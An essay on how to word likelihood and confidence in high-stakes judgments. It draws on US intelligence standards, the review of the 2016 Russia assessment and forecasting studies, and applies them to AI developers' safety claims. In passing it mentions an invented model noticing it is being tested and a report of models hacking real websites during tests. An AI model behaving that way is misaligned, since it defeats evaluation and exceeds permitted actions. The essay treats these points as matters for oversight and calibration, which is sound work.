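Suppose the developer of Model X is deciding whether to let all customers use it for security work. Its staff have tested the model on a practice network, where a complete break-in takes ten steps. In 60 attempts, the best run completed six. (All the details are invented.) A poor draft of the resulting claim might be:

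"We assess that Model X is unlikely to pose a serious cyber risk. We have low confidence in this judgment, and we cannot rule out that the model could assist sophisticated actors. Extensive testing suggests its capabilities remain limited."

A corrected draft is much longer:

"We estimate a 10 to 20 percent chance (very unlikely on the ICD 203 scale) that, by March 31, 2027, an outside team will get Model X to complete all ten steps of our practice break-in. The team will have five security specialists, four weeks and publicly available tools. The model's refusals will be turned off, and nobody may help it during a run. This figure is our judgment and not a measured rate.

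"We have low confidence in this estimate. Only our own staff have run the test, the model got one step further when we gave it better tools, and its output mentioned being tested in 14 of the 60 attempts. The estimate already allows for these doubts, and if it is far off, it is too low."

"If any run gets past step eight, we will raise the estimate above 20 percent. If the outside team's best run still stops at step six after two weeks, we will lower the estimate and raise our confidence to moderate. We would put the chance at about 35 percent with the private tools that some security firms own. Our previous estimate was 5 to 10 percent, and we raised it because of the extra step."

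| Poor draft | Corrected draft | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Low confidence" and "unlikely" in one sentence | Separate sentences | "Low confidence" no longer seems to modify the likelihood |
| "Serious cyber risk" | A set task, team and deadline | Someone can later check whether the claim came true |
| "Unlikely" | A range, then "very unlikely" | "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent under ICD 203, which is above the developer's own estimate |
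| "Cannot rule out" and "could" | Removed | Both fit almost any probability, and the range already covers the chance of success |
| "Extensive testing suggests" | Three weaknesses in the tests | Readers can judge the evidence, and reasons helped in Duke's third experiment |
| No guidance on how to use "low confidence" | A warning that the estimate already includes the doubts and may be too low | Readers are less likely to lower the odds and relax |
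| No mention of new evidence | Results that would change each label | A manager can decide whether to wait for the outside team |
| No assumptions or history | The effect of better tools, and the previous estimate | Readers can see what the figure depends on and why it rose |

An estimate of about 15 percent can be at most 15 points too high, but it can be 85 points too low. The statement "If it is far off, it is too low" follows from this arithmetic, though it may look like an admission that the developer should have chosen a higher figure. A reader who takes low confidence to mean an equal margin of error on both sides will miss this.

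The corrected claim covers less than "serious cyber risk", since a model that fails the practice break-in might still help a skilled attacker with one difficult step. The developer should list such omissions beside the claim, as with the claims about biological weapons. A label this long makes sense only for the few judgments that a decision depends on.

In a summary table, the developer can shorten the label to "10–20% (very unlikely). Low confidence: no outside testing, and the model sometimes noticed the test." The developer should put all of this in one cell, so that anyone who copies the likelihood also copies the reasons for low confidence.

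## Reviewing the labels and recording dissent

An author can follow every rule about wording and still choose the wrong label, and she will have trouble noticing the mistake. US intelligence agencies therefore have other people check major judgments before and after publication. AI developers face fewer such checks, though an unwelcome label may harm them more.

### Who checks a label in US intelligence

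The earliest check is coordination, in which analysts from several agencies examine a draft before its release. According to the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), the National Intelligence Council usually assigns the drafting of a formal assessment and controls its coordination and review, and the process can take months.

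The agencies don't have to agree. Under ODNI's standards, analysts should fully consider significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies, and bring them to customers' attention. But they can record only the disagreements they know about, and the members of Kent's Board discovered too late that they disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant. Coordination would probably work better if everyone wrote down a probability and a confidence level before discussing the wording.

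After publication, evaluators grade some products against ICD 203. Each agency runs its own grading program and reports on it every year to an ODNI deputy director. The deputy director also runs a program across all the agencies, focused on topics or regions chosen each year, and prepares the findings for Congress. The evaluators' rubric has a criterion for each of the nine tradecraft standards, most of them graded from "poor" to "excellent". For accuracy, evaluators record only how clear and how conditional a judgment is, which they can do without knowing whether it came true.

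The agencies use the grades to improve training, but a poor grade comes too late to help a reader who has already acted on the label. Some critics also complain that the grading treats analysis like factory output, though many of them concede that the standards are better than what the agencies had before.

Analysts can also take a complaint to ODNI's analytic ombuds, a senior executive who can't hold any other post there. Analysts from other agencies have to try their own agency's procedures first, unless they believe those procedures wouldn't keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds can arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. ICD 203 doesn't mention any power to change a judgment or its label, so the ombuds presumably has to persuade the agency.

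### How far evaluators agree

Grading is useful only if different evaluators would give a product similar grades. An experiment at the University of Melbourne tested this with 15 raters and 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters were graduates and doctoral students in the humanities who had experience marking essays. They trained for about two hours with the official rubric, minus the criterion on changes from earlier judgments, then graded every report over four days.

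The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports and not from the raters. For a single rater it was 0.37, which counts as poor. Averaging several raters' scores helps because their individual errors partly cancel out. If *r* is the figure for one rater, the expected figure for the average of *k* raters is

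*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

| Raters | Expected from the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

By the usual standard, agreement is good from 0.60 and excellent above 0.75. The researchers advised using at least three raters. They found that dropping the criterion on charts and other visual material raised agreement among three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Removing a vague criterion may therefore improve an organization's consistency as much as hiring more reviewers.

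The raters were not intelligence professionals, and the invented problems included all the information needed to solve them. The researchers expected real reports to be harder to grade. ODNI already uses several evaluators for each product, so the poor result for one rater matters more for an organization where a single reviewer signs off. Agreement among raters also doesn't show that their grades are right, since they may share a bias.

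Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022), in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, surveyed 108 intelligence professionals and found strong support for every part of ICD 203, though more for its aims than for the means of reaching them. Most also believed that their organizations complied with it. That belief is weak evidence of compliance, because people are poor judges of their own organization and trained raters often disagree about whether a report meets its standards.

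### One judgment, two confidence levels

The best-documented dispute over a confidence level is about Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. On December 6, 2016, President Obama told James Clapper, who had signed ICD 203 almost two years earlier, to review all the intelligence on it. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, completed a classified assessment on December 30 and released a public version in January 2017.

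According to the CIA review, the first draft combined three goals of the Russian campaign in a single finding. President Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and denigrate Hillary Clinton, and he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. On December 19, analysts met to review the draft line by line. Everyone was comfortable with "high confidence" for the first two goals, which several good sources supported. The NSA and a few others objected to using it for the third, because there were few sources, nothing corroborated them, and another judgment was possible.

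The drafters then made the third goal a separate judgment. The CIA and FBI gave it high confidence, and the NSA eventually chose moderate. Coordination worked as it should here. If the three goals had stayed in one judgment, the weaker claim would have had the same "high confidence" label as the two well-supported ones, and readers could not have seen where the agencies differed.

The separate confidence levels did not show whether the NSA gave the claim lower odds or only had less trust in the same odds. The NSA's complaints about the sources concerned the evidence, but "the possibility for an alternative judgment" could also mean that it thought the claim less likely to be true. A probability from each agency would have shown readers which it was. When the CIA's reviewers examined the dispute eight years later, they discussed the confidence levels at length but never asked how likely the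 judgment was.

### The case against "high confidence"

John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, ordered the review in May 2025. The CIA reviewers concluded that the claim about helping Trump did not merit high confidence, and that the NSA's "moderate" confidence was more consistent with ICD 203. According to an annex to the assessment, high confidence "generally" indicates high-quality information from multiple sources. The drafters, however, had emphasized a single classified CIA report. Without that report, the judgment rested on the behavior of Russian officials and state media, and on the reasoning that in a two-person race, hurting Clinton meant helping Trump. The reviewers considered this plausible but thought it was an inference.

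ICD 203 doesn't define any confidence level, which weakens the appeal to it. The rule about multiple sources came from the assessment's own annex, and its "generally" allows exceptions. Friedman and Zeckhauser's point that one decisive source can be enough would favor the CIA and FBI, especially because the reviewers accepted that the report was credible.

The reviewers' other arguments were better. The report contained an ambiguous clause about Putin's intentions, and a senior CIA officer said that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found that the drafters' interpretation fitted it best, but they thought the drafters should have been more open about how the information was acquired. The drafters also left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. They quoted part of one such report to support the other two goals and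 omitted the part that conflicted with the third. Both faults are good reasons to lower a confidence level, even when an analyst has many sources.

The process made these problems harder to catch. The main drafters had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to coordinate it. The key report dated from July, but most of the other participants first saw it at or just before the December meeting. Afterwards the head of the NSA wrote to John Brennan, then the CIA director, that his analysts were not "fully comfortable" with the time they had been given. Some of the CIA's drafters had had access to the evidence for months, so the NSA's lower confidence may partly reflect how little time its analysts had with it.

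Agency heads also bypassed the National Intelligence Council, which received the final draft only hours before publication. They left out the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau altogether, so neither could dissent. Brennan wrote to a colleague that the Council would still have a "right to differ" but that he very much hoped it would not use it. Reviewers can make little use of that right if they first see a document on the day it is published.

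The reviewers praised much of the rest. The assessment cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, and the reviewers thought it stated confidence levels and information gaps more rigorously than most intelligence products. Adding up its grades might well have produced a high total, even though one of its most important labels was too strong. Reviewers should therefore check separately any label that a decision or a public argument depends on.

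### Replies to the review

The reviewers still called the overall assessment "defensible". Ratcliffe did not mention this when he released the review in July 2025. The Japan Times reported that he posted that officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals" to get Trump, and that the reviewers' verdict appeared at the bottom of the seventh of eight pages. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accused him of encouraging the rewriting of history and pointed out that much of the review concerned a single sentence. A fault in one confidence level does not show that Russia didn't interfere, or even that the judgment about Trump was false.

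The other main dispute is about the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump's ties to Russia, compiled with funding from his political opponents. FBI leaders insisted on including it. The agency heads put a two-page summary in an annex, with a disclaimer that the analysts had not used it to reach their conclusions. But the main text also listed the annex as support for the judgment about helping Trump. The CIA reviewers thought this gave unsubstantiated claims the status of evidence. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* replies that the dossier played no role in the conclusions.

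Both sides may be right, since the reviewers mainly objected to how the assessment presented the dossier. Its drafters first learned of the dossier on December 20, a day after the meeting on the draft, so it can't have prompted the original judgment. But it did harm the assessment's credibility, and the CIA's head of analysis had warned Brennan that including it in any form would risk this. The agency's two senior officials for Russia had wanted to drop the judgment about helping Trump because they thought it was weakly supported and unnecessary. In practice, disagreement inside one agency can easily disappear, and readers of the assessment could see the NSA's lower confidence level but not these objections. ICD 203's rule on dissent arguably covered the two officials' view as well, since it mentions differences between agencies only as an example.

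The review also had some of the faults it criticized. The CIA did not coordinate it with the other agencies, and a director with a strong interest in the subject had ordered it. Stars and Stripes (2025) noted that Ratcliffe had been a vocal Trump supporter in Congress. Later, as director of national intelligence, he declassified damaging Russian claims about Democrats while acknowledging they might not be true. His motives don't make the reviewers' arguments wrong, and reviewers who only wanted to please him would hardly have called the assessment defensible. But both sides could have trusted a review from outside the CIA more easily.

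### Pressure before and after publication

The clearest sign of political pressure in 2016 is that senior officials announced agreement before the analysts had finished. On December 9, newspapers reported that the agencies had concluded with high confidence that Russia intervened to help Trump. One business day before the coordination meeting, Brennan told CIA staff that he, Clapper and the FBI director had a "strong consensus" about the nature and intent of the interference. The drafters consistently told the CIA reviewers that nobody had pressed them toward a particular conclusion. They may be right, but an analyst can still find it hard to write "moderate confidence" after her director has declared the matter settled. The NSA objected anyway, which suggests that it helps to include possible dissenters from a different organization.

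The CIA routinely reviews its own work on controversial topics, but it did not do so after this assessment, which badly needed a review. Officers involved told the reviewers that the subject was too politically sensitive. When the agency did review the assessment, the subject was at least as political, and the director had been involved with it before.

In May 2026, The Straits Times' *FBI questions CIA officers over Russia assessment in Brennan probe, sources say* reported that agents had questioned about a dozen current and former CIA officers who worked on the assessment. Agents asked about Brennan's role and how much the dossier had shaped the conclusions. Prosecutors were examining whether he had made a false statement to Congress when he discussed the assessment in 2023. By then, the Justice Department, a bipartisan Senate committee and the CIA review had affirmed the assessment's core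 conclusions.

In July, Brennan sued to make the government preserve evidence of what he expects to be a vindictive prosecution (Klasfeld, 2026, *John Brennan launches his 'grand conspiracy' counteroffensive*). In September, his lawyer announced that a Florida grand jury had summoned him to testify the following month (ABC News, 2026, *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation*). News reports up to mid-November mentioned no charges against him.

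The investigation concerns Brennan's conduct and testimony, and nobody has reported that prosecutors treat a confidence level as an offense. But analysts who know that the FBI questioned their colleagues may decide that "moderate" is the safest label for any judgment that could anger a president. That would be hard to detect, because analysts seem to choose "moderate" for most products anyway. A written reason for each level gives analysts some protection, because they can point to it later and a reviewer can check it against the evidence.

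### When a developer labels its own model

An AI developer's staff face a more direct conflict of interest, because the same company sells the model, judges how dangerous it is and pays for the safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the company's safety plans depend partly on its own judgment of a model. If Anthropic determines that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, the model crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic then plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyze logs of all critical development work, and get better than outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its own safeguards. By contrast, its plan for models with opportunities for serious sabotage is to describe their abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports.

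A small change in an estimate can save a company a lot of money. Suppose a company has to add $50 million of safeguards once its staff think a model has "likely" crossed a threshold, which means at least 55 percent under ICD 203. A team whose honest estimate is 57 percent can avoid the cost by writing 54, and no outsider could show that 54 was dishonest. A reviewer with access to many of the company's estimates could still check whether they cluster just below the threshold. If 12 of them fell between 45 and 54 percent and only one between 55 and 64, she would have good reason to ask how the staff chose their figures.

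Developers sometimes choose an inconvenient label. Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk in August, and OpenAI placed Astra in its highest category for cyber capabilities and restricted access to it. But a company may also gain attention by describing its model as dangerously powerful. It's therefore not always clear which way a developer is biased, which is another reason to have someone without a stake check the label.

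Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one company's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It also suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. For now the policy is voluntary. Anthropic aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its Risk Reports, and for models past the automated research threshold it plans a review by at least one expert and "disinterested" outside party. Its table of planned safeguards lists that commitment only for this threshold, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it.

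METR reviewed the February report even though Anthropic's model had not crossed the threshold that would have required a review. The review was effectively a recorded dissent, but it was a separate document, so a reader of Anthropic's table saw only "very low". Under ICD 203, that reader should also have learned of METR's disagreement.

One reviewer may also be too few. In the Melbourne experiment, a single rater's score was unreliable even after training. An outside organization can assign several people to a report, so "at least one party" may be enough if those people grade it separately before discussing it. A developer could publish the separate grades alongside the final verdict.

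The intelligence system still has several checks that AI lacks, or has only in part.

| Check in US intelligence | Nearest equivalent for AI developers |
|---|---|
| Several agencies coordinate on a judgment before publication | Outside reviewers, where a developer invites them; rivals have no say |
| Customers learn when agencies disagree | Reviewers may publish criticism, but usually not beside the rating |
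| Evaluators grade products from every agency with one rubric | No common rubric |
| An ombuds hears analysts' complaints from across the agencies | No ombuds for staff at all developers |
| ODNI reports to Congress on the quality of analysis | Developers publish their own reports, but nobody regularly grades them all for a legislature |

The common rubric would probably be the easiest to copy. A few developers could agree on criteria for confidence levels and have the same panel grade all their reports. An ombuds would need more independence, because an employee who thinks managers softened a rating may not trust an official those managers can fire.

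### What embedded evaluators could add

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Their main advantage would be time with the evidence. A reviewer who receives a finished report has to rely on the developer's choice of tests and examples, much as the analysts in December 2016 had to rely on a draft built around a report they had only just seen. An embedded evaluator could watch the tests, read the transcripts and ask for another run before anyone settles on a rating.

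How much an evaluator's review helps will depend on the conditions of her access. If she can see everything but publish nothing, she can only advise. If the company can end her access when it dislikes her conclusions, she has a reason to soften them. After months with the same colleagues, she may also come to share their assumptions, which would make her agreement less informative. A fixed term of appointment, payment from a source other than the developer, and a second evaluator who has not seen the evidence before would all reduce these problems.

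She should also write down both labels before she learns the developer's. In the earlier example, the developer of Model X put the chance that outside specialists would get the model through all ten steps of a practice break-in at 10 to 20 percent, with low confidence. A dissent could follow directly below:

"The embedded evaluator estimates a 30 to 40 percent chance (unlikely on the ICD 203 scale) that the outside team will succeed. She also has low confidence in her estimate, for the same reasons as the developer. Her estimate is higher than the developer's because one change of tools already took the model a step further, and the outside team will have four weeks to try others."

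This dissent is about likelihood, while in the published Russia assessment the agencies disclosed a difference only in confidence. A manager who reads the dissent knows that the evaluator and the developer trust the evidence about equally but draw different conclusions from it. She can then ask for a trial with more tools before deciding whether to release the model.

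## Checking the labels against what happened

The developer estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that the outside specialists would get Model X through all ten steps of the practice break-in by March 31, 2027. The embedded evaluator estimated 30 to 40 percent. The result will be weak evidence of who was right. Taking the middle of each range, a success is about 2.3 times as likely on the evaluator's estimate as on the developer's (35 percent against 15), and a failure is about 1.3 times as likely on the developer's estimate as on the evaluator's (85 percent against 65). To learn whose estimates to trust, a manager needs to compare many of them with what happened.

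### How to score a set of forecasts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated author gives events an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent of them happen. Discrimination is how well her forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. She needs both, because she could be perfectly calibrated just by giving every event the average rate, which wouldn't separate them at all.

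The Brier score combines the two. It is the average, across all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose four teams forecast the chance that each of ten safeguards will fail when attacked. Testers then attack all ten. One of the first five fails, and so do four of the last five.

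| Team | Forecast for each of the first five | Forecast for each of the last five | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 20% | 80% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | 40% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| D | 0% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Team A is perfectly calibrated, since half the safeguards failed, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which ones to fix. Team B is calibrated and can also tell the weak safeguards from the strong. Teams C and D sort the safeguards as well as Team B does, but C is underconfident and D is overconfident. The scores follow from a formula:

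Brier score = variance of the outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

The variance is the overall failure rate times the overall success rate, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the failure rate in each group of forecasts and the overall rate, which is 0.3² = 0.09 for Teams B, C and D. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the failure rate in that group, which is 0.2² = 0.04 for Team D. For Team D, the variance minus discrimination plus calibration error is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.20.

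The variance depends on the events, not the author, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that a weather forecaster can get a good score much more easily in Phoenix than in St. Louis, where the weather varies more.

### The Canadian record

The best evidence about real intelligence reports comes from the Canadian unit that put numbers beside its probability words. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied its 15 analysts' work on the Middle East and Africa from March 2005 to December 2011. Barnes was again assessing his own unit, but two outside experts decided whether each event had happened. They agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

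The 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis had an average Brier score of 0.074 (a variance of 0.240, less 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error). The analysts put 94 percent of events on the correct side of 50 percent. Their stated probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points, mostly through underconfidence, so the events they thought likely happened more often than they forecast. They were most underconfident about hard questions and the ones that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that a professional habit of caution explains the underconfidence.

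The scores cover only 39 percent of the 3,881 judgments that Mandel and Barnes collected. A quarter of the judgments were explanations of events, and 15 percent were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Among the remaining forecasts, about 16 percent used words such as "could" or "might" that were too vague to convert to a number, and about 20 percent of those with numbers had no clear outcome. Leaving out the vague forecasts doesn't seem to explain the good results, because the average score rose only to 0.097 when Mandel and Barnes counted them as 50 percent guesses.

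*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) continued the work with 3,622 forecasts. The researchers could not code 1,609 of them (44 percent). They translated the probability words in the rest into numbers and again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

Readers probably received less accurate forecasts than these scores suggest, because the unit included its numbers only in internal versions of the reports. Mandel and Irwin reviewed about a decade of this research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) and found that accuracy falls substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations of the probability words.

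A long record also lets an organization correct recurring errors in its forecasts. Mandel and Barnes found that they could reduce the average error from about 13 points to about 5 by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance changing 75 percent to 90 and 90 percent to 100. They advised other organizations to study their own forecasts before doing the same. Applying this rule to safety claims would be reckless, because it would change a 10 percent chance that a safeguard fails to zero.

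### American reports and a prediction market

Nobody can give a similar figure for US intelligence as a whole. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, write that the agencies do not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates. ODNI's evaluators grade how clear a judgment is but not whether it proved accurate.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, tested the forecasts in 41 well-regarded intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014. They turned passages from the reports into 99 questions with definite answers. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability they implied for each question. Other analysts traded on the same questions in a classified prediction market, where people use points to buy and sell shares in an outcome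 and the price serves as a probability. On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcome by 30 percentage points and the reports' implied probabilities by 42.

| Probability | Reports: questions | Reports: share that happened | Market: questions | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
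| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Both sets of forecasts were too high for most events. If the readers understood the reports correctly, events that the reports made sound about 70 percent likely happened only a third of the time.

The study's main weakness is that it relied on readers' interpretations of the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalyzed the data and found that these interpretations tended to follow the readers' own opinions, which they had recorded just beforehand. Their personal forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, about the same as the market's 0.188. Their estimates of what the reports implied scored 0.252, no better than answering 50 percent every time. The five readers also differed so much in skill that the choice of readers would largely determine how accurate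 the reports seemed. Mandel concluded that the study could neither confirm nor rule out an advantage for the market.

The study is better evidence about wording than about accuracy. Readers' interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered. Stastny and Lehner give an invented passage modeled on the real ones, in which analysts assess "with moderate confidence" that a country will be "more at risk" of violence and "cannot rule out" that one group will confront another. The passage includes a confidence level but no likelihood, so a reader has to guess the odds before anyone can score them.

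### Tournaments and quick answers from officials

IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded a tournament that ran for several years to find better ways of forecasting. It began with five groups from universities and industry, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, an article by some of the researchers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports on two years of the tournament, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The same people tended to do well over time. Participants with training in probability, or working in teams that discussed their reasons, were more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers, whose group won the tournament, report that its best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts.

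They also cite a newspaper report that the tournament's methods had beaten the intelligence agencies' forecasts. People have since repeated this as a claim about "superforecasters", the tournament's most accurate participants. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Oliver objects that one study cited for the claim covered 139 questions and was not about superforecasters. The study took forecasts from a selection of the tournament's thousands of participants and compared those forecasts with the analysts' prediction market, not with finished reports.

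*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports much less flattering results. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman asked 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to estimate the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Participants made 63,130 estimates in all.

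When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true only 57 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had useful knowledge, but their overconfidence canceled out its value.

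Officials did no better when they used words. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time. They were also too ready to believe whatever statement they read. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to each pair should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. A safety team could run the same check by asking half its evaluators for the chance that a safeguard will hold and the other half for the chance that it will fail.

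### Why the Canadians looked underconfident and the officials overconfident

The two studies measured different things. The Canadian forecasts came from finished reports by specialists, who had consulted colleagues and had to defend their estimates to a manager. Friedman's officials answered a survey on many subjects in one sitting, and he describes the results as a measure of their intuitions. Careful work and review could plausibly remove much of the overconfidence, or even replace it with excessive caution.

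The choice of questions probably matters too. An analyst writing a report can concentrate on events she knows something about, but a survey respondent has to answer the questions she is given. Tetlock and Mellers note that more than half of the Canadian forecasts earned a nearly perfect score and that 96 percent looked less than a year ahead. Mandel and Barnes had asked experts to mark the harder questions, and the analysts did well on those too. Tetlock and Mellers replied, "Harder than what?" The experts had rated the questions afterwards, when it is easy to think an outcome was predictable all along.

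The 2017 follow-up gives some reasons to think easy questions were not the main explanation. Forecasts in the reports' most authoritative judgments were as accurate as the rest, and the most certain forecasts, which should have been the easiest, discriminated less well than the others. But nobody has given both groups the same task, so we don't know how the Canadian analysts would have done on Friedman's questions, or how his officials would have done after a month of research.

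A risk report that several teams have reviewed is more like the Canadian reports, although its writers have seen far fewer similar forecasts succeed or fail. A quick staff survey, such as the one Anthropic relied on in February to rate automated research, is more like Friedman's. His results give good reason to distrust a near-unanimous answer from such a survey.

Overconfidence seems fairly easy to reduce. Friedman gave a random group of officials a text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident, which took about two minutes to read. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of officials who had not read it. They still scored worse than someone who always answered 50 percent. Friedman could not test whether the effect lasted.

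### Whether high confidence means fewer mistakes

Apparently nobody has shown that intelligence judgments with high confidence are right more often than those with low confidence. The studies above scored likelihoods but did not test confidence levels. Friedman found that officials who gave more extreme probabilities tended to be less accurate overall, but an extreme probability is not the same as a high confidence level.

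If authors use the two labels properly, high-confidence judgments need not be right more often than low-confidence ones. Suppose a developer gives 100 claims a 70 percent likelihood, half with high confidence and half with low confidence. If the estimates already allow for every known doubt, about 35 claims in each half should come true. A large difference would suggest that the developer had used the confidence label to express likelihood.

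A better test of the confidence levels is whether new evidence changes low-confidence estimates more than high-confidence ones, as it should for the two teams that both put a safeguard's failure rate at 10 percent. A developer can check this by recording its estimates before and after outside testing. The confidence levels are informative if the low-confidence estimates move by an average of 12 points and the high-confidence ones by 3, but readers can ignore them if both groups move by about 8. This tests only one part of confidence, but developers can get a result within weeks, even for claims that nobody can settle.

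### What a score of 15 out of 20 proves

Suppose a developer labels 20 safety claims "very likely" and 15 of them come true. ICD 203 defines "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent, so a scorer might count each claim as 87.5 percent, the middle of the band. If the developer were calibrated, 17 or 18 of the claims should have come true.

Each true claim adds (1 − 0.875)² = 0.016 to the total, and each false one adds 0.875² = 0.766. The Brier score is therefore about 0.203, while a calibrated author would expect about 0.109. This looks like clear overconfidence, but luck could explain it. If each claim really had an 87.5 percent chance and the outcomes were independent, the chance of five or more failures would be

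1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4)] = 1 − 0.905 = 0.095

where P(*k*) is the binomial probability of exactly *k* failures in 20 claims. A calibrated author would do this badly about one time in ten. If all her claims belonged at the bottom of the band, at 80 percent, she would do so 37 percent of the time and would still have used the right word. This is another cost of rounding an estimate to a verbal band.

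Under a stricter standard, a reviewer might object only after six or more failures. She would then wrongly accuse the calibrated author about 3 percent of the time, but she would fail to catch an author whose "very likely" claims came true only 70 percent of the time in 42 percent of cases. A test with 100 claims would separate the two much more reliably, since a calibrated author would get 75 or fewer right only about once in 2,000 tests.

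All of this assumes that the claims come true or fail independently. Suppose the 20 claims concern four models, and the five claims about each model come true or fail together because they all depend on whether it recognizes tests. Five failures then amount to one mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41 percent, so the record provides almost no evidence about calibration.

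### Which safety claims anyone can score

The Canadian unit produced about 220 usable forecasts a year. An AI developer could probably match that only by labeling many routine claims as well as its main judgments.

| Kind of claim | What would settle it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model X will pass a stated test by a stated date | The test result | The test may not resemble real use |
| Another team will reproduce a result | The second team's result | The author has to define in advance how close is close enough |
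| An incident of a stated kind will happen by a stated date | Incident reports | Nobody may notice the incident or disclose it |
| A model behaved well for a stated reason | Sometimes a further experiment | Several reasons may be partly true |
| A catastrophe will happen within a year | The catastrophe | It is too rare to give a useful record |

Forecasts of test results are the easiest to score, because developers run many tests and usually learn the results within weeks. These forecasts can also reveal a shared bias. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, found in 2026 that experts had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Someone who expects slow progress will tend to get many benchmark questions wrong in the same direction, so such a result is better evidence of a shared bias than of each expert's skill. The bias matters for safety because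 someone who has it would probably be too sure that the next model can't do something dangerous.

A developer could improve its record by forecasting only what it already knows. To guard against this, an outsider can choose some of the questions or compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that each new model will do as well as the last. If the rule's Brier score is 0.07 and the developer's is 0.08, the developer's judgment has added nothing, even though 0.08 looks excellent.

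Before an outside team tries to replicate a result, the developer can also state the likelihood that the team's measured failure rate will be within five percentage points of the developer's. If these forecasts are often wrong, readers learn how much to discount results that nobody has repeated.

Incidents matter more to the public, but they may not be discovered until later. By August, Anthropic had learned that its models had hacked real websites during tests. Anyone who scored a forecast of "no such incident" before that discovery would have marked it correct. A developer that doesn't look for incidents can also appear accurate when it predicts that there will be none. Scorers should therefore wait some months after the deadline and note who was looking for incidents.

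Some claims about harm have likelihoods but no clear way to settle them. In 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" make cyberattacks worse over the next two years. That period is over, and attacks can in principle be counted, but scoring the judgment would also require knowing how many attacks there would have been without AI.

Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are almost impossible to score. Suppose one author puts the chance at 1 in 100 per year and another at 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a catastrophe are about 1.1 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first, so a scorer who observes them has almost no reason to prefer either. The scorer can only check the inputs to such an estimate, such as how many groups try to misuse a model and how often they get past its safeguards.

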